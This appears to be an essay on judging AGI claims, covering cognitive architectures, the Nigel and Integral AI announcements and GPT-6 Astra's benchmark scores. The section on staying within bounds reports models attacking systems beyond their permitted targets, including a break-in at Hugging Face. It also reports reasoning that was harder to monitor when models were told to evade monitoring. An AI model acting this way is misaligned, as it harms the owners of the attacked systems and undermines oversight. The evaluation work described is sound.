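Yann LeCun, who was then the chief AI scientist at Meta, presented his design differently. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) calls itself a position paper and includes a discussion of what it leaves unsolved. The architecture has six modules:

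- a perception module, which estimates the current state of the world
- a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the results of possible actions
- a cost module, which scores how undesirable a state is
- an actor, which looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost
- a short-term memory
- a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

LeCun's central proposal is that the world model should learn by converting both the present and the future into short summaries, then predicting the second summary from the first. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. The summaries can leave out the leaves and keep the car that is about to turn. Training has to prevent the system from giving everything the same summary, because its predictions would then be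 perfect but useless.

LeCun's colleagues at Meta then built models that learn in this way, first from images and later from video. One of them, V-JEPA 2 (2025), was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories it had not seen during training, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and place it elsewhere. This is good evidence for the prediction method and for planning a few movements ahead. The robot experiments did not test the configurator, which matters more for generality because it would have to adapt one system to many different tasks.

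### How many architectures get built

Four famous projects are a small sample, and surveys of the field are of limited help. Alexei Samsonovich's *Toward a Unified Catalog of Implemented Cognitive Architectures* (2010) covers only implemented systems and relies on descriptions that their developers supplied. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research*, by Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos, covers 84 architectures, of which 49 were still under active development. It also includes only architectures that had been implemented and applied to something.

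We therefore can't learn from either survey what fraction of proposed architectures anyone ever built. That would require a list of all the proposals, including those that were published but never implemented. The word "implemented" can also overstate what was built, since a program that runs one experiment on memory may count as an implementation of an architecture that is supposed to explain the whole mind. The surveys do show that researchers can turn many such designs into useful programs, but a useful program is far short of an AGI.

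### Goertzel's defence of unfinished designs

Goertzel has a serious explanation, which he calls cognitive synergy, for why a good design might show few results until late in the project. Each method in an architecture such as CogPrime runs into a combinatorial explosion when it works alone. A reasoning program, for instance, soon has far too many possible inferences to try. But a memory of similar problems and a way of directing attention can narrow down which inferences to try, and the reasoning program's results can guide the other parts in turn. The methods might therefore work very well together even though each works badly alone.

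If this is right, performance will not rise steadily as developers add parts. Suppose a household robot needs vision, language, memory, planning and control of its arms to bring somebody a cup of tea. A robot with only four of the five will bring no tea. A critic who tested it at that stage and concluded that the design had failed would be wrong, and so would a funder who cancelled the project for that reason.

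If a sound design and a hopeless one would both perform badly until they were complete, a weak partial system is not evidence for or against its design. Anyone who relies on synergy to excuse poor early results therefore needs some other reason to expect the finished system to work.

It also matters whether anything could show that the design was wrong. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a design is sound or unsound, and the developers name three milestones. If the design is sound, it has an 80% chance of reaching each one, and if it is unsound, a 20% chance. If it misses all three, and the misses are independent, the odds that it is sound fall from 1 to 1 to

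$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{3}=\frac{1}{64},$$

or about 1.5%. But if the developers say that a sound design would probably miss the milestones as well, the reader has no reason to change the original 50%. The project could then fail for decades without losing any credibility.

Researchers could test some predictions of synergy early. The theory implies that one method can help another that is stuck, which can be tested with only two parts. Researchers could collect problems on which the reasoning program fails alone, add the mechanism for directing attention, and see whether it solves more of them with the same amount of computation. One failure would not refute the theory, since some parts might be of little use to each other. But if none of the pairs helped, Goertzel would have to explain why all five parts should work well together when no two of them do. A design with five parts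 has ten pairs, which is a manageable number of experiments, while a design with ten parts has 45.

The number of parts matters because designers are tempted to add more. De los Riscos and colleagues mention Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller's earlier attempt at a general architecture for humanlike thought, which drew on CogPrime, LIDA, MicroPsi, two other architectures and a form of deep learning. Critics thought it assembled separate pieces instead of identifying what the sources had in common. Whenever such a system performs poorly, its developers can say that one more piece is missing. They could avoid this by stating in advance which parts are essential, how much computing power the system needs, and what it should be able to do within, say, a year of having those parts and that computing power. If it then failed, that would be strong evidence against the design.

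### Cherniak's argument about size

Cherniak argued that even a careful reader with the complete design could not, in practice, check a program as large as the human mind without experiments. He began by estimating how much such a program would have to contain.

| Contents | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| General knowledge | 100,000 |
| Memories of particular events | 2,000,000 |
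| Goals | 100,000 |
| Patterns for recognising sights, sounds and other sensations | 400,000 |
| Patterns of movement | 200,000 |
| **Total** | **About 3,000,000** |

The figure for memories comes from a calculation. A life of 70 years lasts about 36 million minutes. If a person spends a third of them in dreamless sleep, learns one thing in each of the others and forgets nine tenths of what they learn, between two and three million memories remain. Cherniak didn't claim that any of these numbers was accurate, but he compared the total with the number of connections in the brain. He found about a million connections per memory, enough to store some 60 typed pages.

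Cherniak compared a program for the mind with the planned software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Estimates for that software ran up to 10 million lines, and the computer scientist David Parnas had resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could make it trustworthy. Cherniak estimated that a program for the mind would be at least 100 times as large. Studies at the time found about one error in every 100 statements, even in carefully tested software. At that rate, a program of a billion lines would contain about 10 million errors.

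Programs are hard to check partly because of their size and partly because their steps interact. A computer's memory can also be enormous, but a manufacturer can test it by checking samples, because each element works more or less independently. In a program, one step can lead to many others, and each of those to many more, so the number of possible paths soon becomes too large to check. Beliefs interact as well. The most obvious way to find out whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to check every combination of true and false. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would still not have finished checking 138 independent beliefs.

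The designers also could not easily divide the program into modules and check each one. A person's beliefs about the weather may affect their plans, their mood and how they interpret a remark, so an error in one place can spread to others. Cherniak also expected the mind's program to be a "kludge", a messy collection of special-purpose methods, because neat general methods are often too slow. Mathematical proofs of correctness work best on neat programs, and Parnas had seen such proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines.

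Programmers have since proved much larger programs correct, so this last figure is out of date. In 2009, a team verified seL4, an operating system core with several thousand lines of code. However, a proof of correctness shows only that a program does what its specification says. Engineers can write a specification for an operating system, but nobody has written one for general intelligence that is both exact enough for such a proof and realistic about time and memory, and better proof methods do not provide one.

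Cherniak's target was also narrower than AGI. He asked whether anyone could establish that a program was a correct and complete model of the *human* mind, down to its errors. An AGI would not have to match a person in that way, and it might be much neater. Its design might consist of a few thousand lines of code that learn everything else from experience, as the programs that train language models do. A team of experts could check those lines thoroughly and know exactly how the system learned. They would still have little idea what it would have learned after a year, because that knowledge would be stored in learned parameters that nobody could inspect.

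Cherniak recommended testing the program on a representative sample of inputs instead, an approach Shieber later analysed for the Turing test. This requires a running program and a decision about which inputs matter, which Cherniak pointed out depends on what people want from the program. Even good results may not persuade everyone. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, had outperformed doctors for over a decade, yet an expert at the National Library of Medicine knew of only a handful of diagnostic programs in regular clinical use, and MYCIN was not one of them.

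### Why Babbage's engine was predictable

Some unbuilt designs deserve confidence. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine No. 2 between 1847 and 1849 but never built it. The Science Museum in London finished building its calculating section, which has about 4,000 parts, in 1991. The team used modern machine tools but made the parts no more precisely than engineers of Babbage's time could have. The engine worked and gave results to 31 digits.

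The engine calculates tables of numbers using only addition. For example, the formula *x*² + *x* + 41 gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 when *x* goes from 0 to 4. The differences between neighbouring values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the differences between those differences are always 2. To get the next value, one adds 2 to 8, which makes 10, and then adds 10 to 61, which makes 71, the same as 5² + 5 + 41. The engine does this with up to seven levels of differences, so it can handle formulas with powers up to *x*⁷. Each turn of the handle adds the numbers in one column of wheels to those in the next.

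It was reasonable to expect the engine to work for several reasons. The task was exact, so anyone could work out the correct value of every table entry in advance. People already used the method by hand, and nobody doubted the arithmetic. The machine repeated a few mechanisms many times, so engineers who understood how one wheel adds to another and carries a digit understood most of the design. They also knew how gears and levers behave. Related machines also provided evidence. Babbage had assembled a working section of an earlier engine in 1832, and the Swedish inventors Georg and Edvard Scheutz had built complete difference engines of their own by the 1850s.

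Even so, the museum's team had to correct some errors in the drawings when they prepared them for manufacture. The errors were minor, and the engineers could see how to fix them because they knew what each part was for. An equally small mistake in Cyc's rules or CogPrime's method of directing attention might be much harder to find, since a poor result could come from any of the parts or from the way they interact.

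A design for AGI usually lacks most of these advantages. Its task is open-ended, nobody can carry out the whole method by hand, its parts are very different from one another, and the system has to deal with surroundings that its designers don't control. These problems affect some parts of a design much more than others. A reader could be quite confident that OpenCog's developers would manage to build a shared store of knowledge, as they did, but should have been much less confident about what would happen when five methods of learning and reasoning all used it at once.

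Babbage's case also shows why a failure to build a machine is weak evidence against its design. He lost government support after a quarrel with his engineer and years of delay on the earlier engine, none of which reflected a fault in the later drawings. Developers who lack the money to build an AGI can fairly make the same argument. Their case would be stronger if they also had an equivalent of the 1832 section, a working piece that already does on a small scale what the whole is supposed to do.

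### Credit for ideas that nobody has built

People can deserve credit for a design long before anyone knows whether it works. After LeCun published his architecture, Schmidhuber accused him in July 2022 of repeating essential work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it. Schmidhuber pointed to his own group's papers on neural networks that learn a model of the world and use it to plan, systems that break a plan into subgoals, and artificial curiosity, which rewards a system for finding things it can learn to predict.

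In an interview with ZDNet that September, LeCun replied by describing a long chain of achievements: having the idea, getting it to work on a toy problem and then on a real one, explaining why it works, and putting it to use. He thought it ridiculous to give all the credit to whoever had the idea.

Schmidhuber's early papers did contain several of these ideas, some with small experiments, and a later author who uses an idea should cite its source, whether or not the first version achieved much. LeCun is also right that the later steps are achievements of their own. Planning robot movements in 2025 required large collections of video, much faster computers and a reliable way to stop the summaries from all becoming the same, and none of these followed from a 1990 paper. But LeCun's own architecture was mostly an idea when he published it, so by his standard he should get only part of the credit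 if somebody else makes it work.

A more extreme case is *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition* (2022). Its author had once told a colleague that if someone gave him a grossly inefficient program that was an AI, he would improve it until it ran on a real computer. The paper sets out to supply that program. In theory the program always halts, but it is unusable unless the computer is infinitely fast or the world is extremely simple. The author offers some guidance on improving it and hopes readers will succeed. Anyone who did would have solved nearly all of the practical problem, and it would be hard to argue that the original program deserved most of the credit.

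Credit for an idea can be divided among several people over many years, but whether a system is an AGI doesn't depend on who thought of what first. Historians credit Babbage with designing a general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s, without claiming that he built one.

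## Applying the criteria to actual claims

Some companies that claim AGI have gone further than Babbage and built a running system, which outsiders could test if they had access. Using Pennachin and Goertzel's definition, they could check whether the system solves varied problems and whether it controls itself. The definition also mentions thoughts and feelings, but no agreed test exists for those, and none of the claims discussed here depends on them.

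### What to check

Shieber's warning about the "cooked demo" applies here too, so a good result is stronger evidence of breadth if someone other than the developer picked the tasks. Testing more domains also strengthens the evidence. A system that can handle half of all domains has a 1 in 2 chance of passing a test in one randomly chosen domain, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten tests in ten randomly chosen domains.

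The tasks should also be new to the system and its builders. Testers usually ensure this by keeping the test secret. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) instead offers twelve public tests for systems that learn by predicting streams of ten-bit signals. The signals have no meaning, so knowledge gained elsewhere is of little use. But because the tests are public, a developer can build a program around them. In Šprogar's view, a system that fails any of the tests is not generally intelligent, but a pass is meaningful only if the builders didn't know the tests, and nobody has yet reported one.

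The tester also has to set the pass mark before the test. Otherwise a company could run a test, see a score of 60%, and announce that 60% was the threshold for AGI.

To assess self-control, a tester can record who breaks the job into steps, how often people intervene, how long the system works alone, and whether it stays within its instructions. A long running time counts only if the job requires decisions, since a thermostat also works alone for years. The tester should count sensible questions separately from times when people had to step in to fix a problem, because a system that asks before spending its user's money is showing good judgment. Straying from the task by mistake shows a lack of self-control, but an autonomous system might also disobey on purpose, which would be more a safety problem than a lack of self-control.

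### Nigel, the assistant that silenced phones

In August 2016 Kimera Systems, a company in Portland, Oregon, launched Nigel, a program that learned from what people did with their smartphones. Kimera's chief executive, Mounir Shita, had worked on the approach since 2005. According to insideHPC's *Kimera Systems Delivers Nigel* (2016), the company announced the "first commercial human-like intelligence technology" for connected devices and said the technology had arrived decades before most experts expected.

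Kimera described several successes. In one test, everybody due at a meeting had Nigel on their phone. Someone running late texted a colleague, "is everyone there?" The colleague had silenced his phone and didn't see the message, but Nigel checked the locations and calendars of the others and replied, "everyone is here except you." In another test, when people paused outside a restaurant, Nigel showed them a menu with only the dishes that suited them.

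The best-documented test took place in cinemas. insideHPC's *Nigel Artificial Intelligence Learns Common Sense Via Observation* (2016) reports that Kimera told its testers to take their phones to the cinema and gave them "some guidance". Nigel detected similarities in how people treated their phones there, and began to dim and silence phones when their owners entered a cinema. Kimera Systems (2017) later wrote that this had taken three days of observation, and that Nigel's learning was free from "any human intervention whatsoever". The second claim is too strong, because the company had chosen the place and guided the testers. If the guidance included advice on when to silence a phone, the testers were in effect teaching Nigel what to do.

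A much simpler program could have done the same thing by recording what people do with their phones in each type of place and copying any action that nine out of ten of them take. It would silence phones in cinemas without understanding what a film is. To show that Nigel did more, Kimera could have tested both programs in situations that the simple one would get wrong, such as a cinema hosting a trade fair.

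The evidence for breadth was also thin. Kimera reported that after observing a user reject every call at dinner except the babysitter's, Nigel did the same the next time the user and his wife went out. This and Nigel's other successes were all in phone management. Kimera argued that Nigel's code contained nothing written for specific uses, and concluded that the technology worked "without any domain restrictions". But that argument is about the design, and results from a single domain could not show that the technology worked in others.

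When Kimera launched Nigel, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked the right questions: "What can 'Nigel' actually do?" and "How do we evaluate it?" (GeekWire, *KImera's Nigel is born*). InsideHPC's *Kimera Systems Closes Initial Funding for Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough* (2016) reports that one investor had consulted several AI experts before putting money into the company. Those experts may have looked carefully, but nobody else could check what they saw.

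To its credit, Kimera made a prediction that outsiders could have checked. In June 2017, the company described Nigel as still at the "baby stage" and said it expected Nigel to read and write at an elementary school level within twelve months. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) still listed Nigel among 72 active AGI projects. Its entry describes a personal assistant whose code Kimera had not released and a cryptocurrency called NigelCoins that people earned by supplying sensor data, but it does not mention reading or writing.

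It is unclear what became of Nigel after that. Shita kept working on theories of intelligence. His introduction on System Malfunction's podcast *AI Critic* describes him as the founder of EraNova Global, a physics-based research programme, but doesn't mention Nigel.

### Integral AI's three criteria

Integral AI, a Tokyo company led by the former Google researcher Jad Tarifi, did better than Kimera in one respect. When it announced "the world's first AGI-capable model" in December 2025, it also published a definition. Integral AI requires a system to:

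- teach itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human help
- do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects
- use no more energy in learning a skill than a person would.

The energy criterion is unusual and quite demanding. ARC Prize puts the power consumption of a human brain at 20 watts. At that rate, the brain of someone who takes ten hours to learn to pack boxes uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which a computer drawing one kilowatt would use in 12 minutes. If the person's whole body counts, at about 100 watts, the computer could run for an hour. If the total includes the model's earlier training, a fair comparison might also include the person's childhood, and 20 years of brain activity uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Integral AI refers to the "total energy cost" of learning but did not publish a figure for either the human or the model.

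The criteria don't set a minimum number of skills, so a robot that taught itself to fold towels, safely and cheaply, would arguably meet all three for that task. To support a claim of generality, the company would have to show that its system meets the criteria in several unrelated domains.

The evidence in the announcement is one sentence about robotics. Integral AI reported that robots were "observed acquiring new skills in real-world environments without human supervision". It did not name the skills or give the number of robots, the length of the trials or the failure rate. Ten months earlier, the company had been more specific about a related platform, Genesis. *Integral AI Unveils Genesis* (2025) lists pouring liquids, scooping powder, cutting, packing and handling wires among the skills the platform had mastered, and mentions a demonstration for Honda's research division. But Genesis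 could learn either from its own trials or from people who guided it, and the list doesn't indicate which skills it learned alone, the only ones that would count under the first criterion.

Tarifi says the new model plans, acts, produces its own training data from the results, and then consolidates its memories in a process he compares to dreaming. He says this lets it keep changing its own parameters without losing older skills. Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, found this credible enough to suggest that AGI, or at least its foundation, might have arrived. Learning new skills without losing older ones would be an important advance and easy to test. Someone could teach the robot to pour, then to cut, then to pack, and check after each lesson whether it could still pour. Danaylov gives no results from such a test, and no outside test seems to have followed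 the announcement.

Integral AI also described the model as "still in its infancy", which makes it harder to tell what "AGI-capable" means. If the model already met the three criteria, it was an AGI by the company's own definition, and the weaker phrase was unnecessary. If it would meet them only after more development, the announcement was a forecast. The comparison with an infant could still support the claim if, a year later, Integral AI published a record of its robots learning many unrelated things.

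### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a much more serious candidate, because outsiders can use it and several have tested it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch the start of the "AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to the AGI Society. Information Age reports that he emphasized Astra's skill at operating a computer, including spreadsheets and online forms. Three days after news of the launch briefing broke, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived".

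Neither man gave a definition or a pass mark. Huang also had a commercial interest, because his company, Nvidia, sells AI chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already declared AGI in March, that he had called the milestone senseless in August, and that his September post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors used to train Astra. The researcher Gary Marcus accused him of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". A commercial interest is a reason to look at the test results instead of the announcement, though it doesn't make a claim false.

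The most impressive results come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize picked the games, kept the ones it used for scoring private, and tested people on them first, so the test does well on three of the four checks for breadth. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features (Provider Adapter) |
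|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model reasons afresh on each turn of a game, and the harnesses differ in what they carry over from earlier turns. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long sessions so that the model can continue to use earlier work. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

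Astra's lower score, 62.7%, was still a large advance on the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the fair comparison because, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the standard harness. News reports often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead.

ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI. It had said when it launched the games that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. It argues that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. The test falls short on the fourth check because the games are all one kind of task.

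Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It does not give the harness for each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts either, so the scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. If a near-perfect score were enough to qualify a system as AGI, three companies would now have one.

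### Office work and staying within bounds

Astra did less well at the kind of work Brockman emphasised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), concludes that Astra excels where the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague.

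That reading is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it, because OpenAI's table has no human results for these tests. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be a serious failure if experienced office workers scored 95%, but close to their level if they scored 45%. The comparison with other models is clearer, since Astra beat the next best in the table, Claude Fable 5.1, by ten percentage points. But according to TNW, tests by the firm Artificial Analysis put Astra level with its predecessor overall and showed that it had got worse at some economically valuable tasks.

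The evidence on self-control is better for Astra than for either earlier system, although most of it comes from OpenAI. Astra infers the goals of the games and plans its own steps. On OSWorld 2.0, it works for roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI says Astra fills routine gaps in its instructions, asks questions when the answers could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before making consequential decisions. But the company does not report how often people had to help it.

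OpenAI also tested whether Astra stays within its instructions. After an earlier model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and the opportunity to attack systems beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of attempts. Zero failures in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. In a separate test of computer use, with tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, Astra misbehaved 2.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for Sol.

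Two details make these figures less certain. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, so an outsider might find it harder to tell whether Astra was following its instructions for the right reasons. TNW also reports that Fortune found OpenAI had changed five of its published metrics after the launch. Astra's rate on one test of false statements went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. That may well be true, but it is also a reason to prefer tests run by someone other than OpenAI.

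### The three claims compared

| Check | Nigel | Integral AI's model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picked the tasks? | Kimera | Integral AI | ARC Prize for the games; various groups for the rest |
| Were they held out? | No evidence | No evidence | Yes for the games; varies elsewhere |
| How many domains? | One, managing a phone | Robotics, with no skills named | Many, including games, mathematics, coding and office work |
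| What score passes? | None stated | A limit on energy, with no measurements | Human median for the games; none for AGI |
| Who sets the subgoals? | Not shown; most reported actions were single steps | The model, according to the company | Mostly the model |
| How often do people intervene? | Testers received guidance | Never, according to the company | Not reported |
| How long does it work alone? | Not reported | Not reported | About 40 minutes per task in one test |
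| Does it stay within its instructions? | Not reported | Not reported | Usually, in OpenAI's own tests |

Kimera and Integral AI could have settled most of the argument about their systems, whatever the results, by letting outsiders test them in several domains. Until they do, it is reasonable to conclude only that nobody has shown either system to be general, which is a weaker claim than saying that neither is.

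More results would not settle the argument about Astra, because people who have seen the same scores disagree about whether they amount to AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that they do. The research company wrote its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before the launch, which makes it hard to accuse it of choosing a threshold to fit the result. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It judges that Astra builds tools well, learns within a single session, and collaborates unreliably but just well enough to meet the definition.

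Forrester's first stage of AGI, however, requires a system only to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could meet this requirement and still fail the checks for both breadth and self-control. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition of AGI, which requires autonomous action across domains. Astra is clearly broader than the first stage requires, but Forrester's "yes" and ARC Prize's refusal partly answer different questions.

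At the other extreme, Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but requiring a system to have no such failures is a very strict standard. People also fail at things that others find trivial, and a single odd failure would not show that a system was narrow. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that nobody can judge whether a system is AGI without a stable definition. This seems too pessimistic, because people can still say which definitions Astra meets.

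### Where the system ends

Even people who agree on a definition may disagree about what to apply it to. With the standard harness, Astra is like a player who forgets everything between moves except what is in a notebook. The 62.7% therefore measures note-taking as well as the ability to learn a game. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under these conditions, and the standard harness treats every company's model alike. But the people who set the human baseline played with their memories intact, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with them.

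Every test needs a harness, because something has to show the model the game and carry out its moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol a month earlier. The important question is how much of the solution the harness contains. Unlike a prompt that contains a complete chess program, the adapter uses standard features of OpenAI's service, which any developer can switch on and which have nothing to do with games.

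In another run, Astra played a maze game with guards using PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. It first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. These programs count in Astra's favour because it wrote them during the game. ARC Prize rightly adds that the human players had no such tools, so the result reflects the model and its tools together. TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Whether Claude or Nvidia's engineers deserve more credit for that result depends on whether the same harness would help with tasks the engineers had not seen.

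Where the system's boundary is drawn also affects whether Astra has a long-term memory, which Hendrycks's team requires for a full score. Forrester notes that what Astra learns in a game is lost when the run ends. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work after its immediate memory has filled up. The model alone may fail a test of what it remembers after a month while the model with Codex passes, and both results would be correct because they describe different systems.

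A sensible rule is to count a harness as part of the system if it stays the same for every task. OpenAI's launch results don't meet this condition because the company reports the best score from any level of reasoning effort, added special instructions for one coding test, and used other setups elsewhere. This is a common way to show a model's best performance, but the scores don't all describe one fixed system. To support a claim of AGI, OpenAI would have to run a single setup on every task, including the office work.
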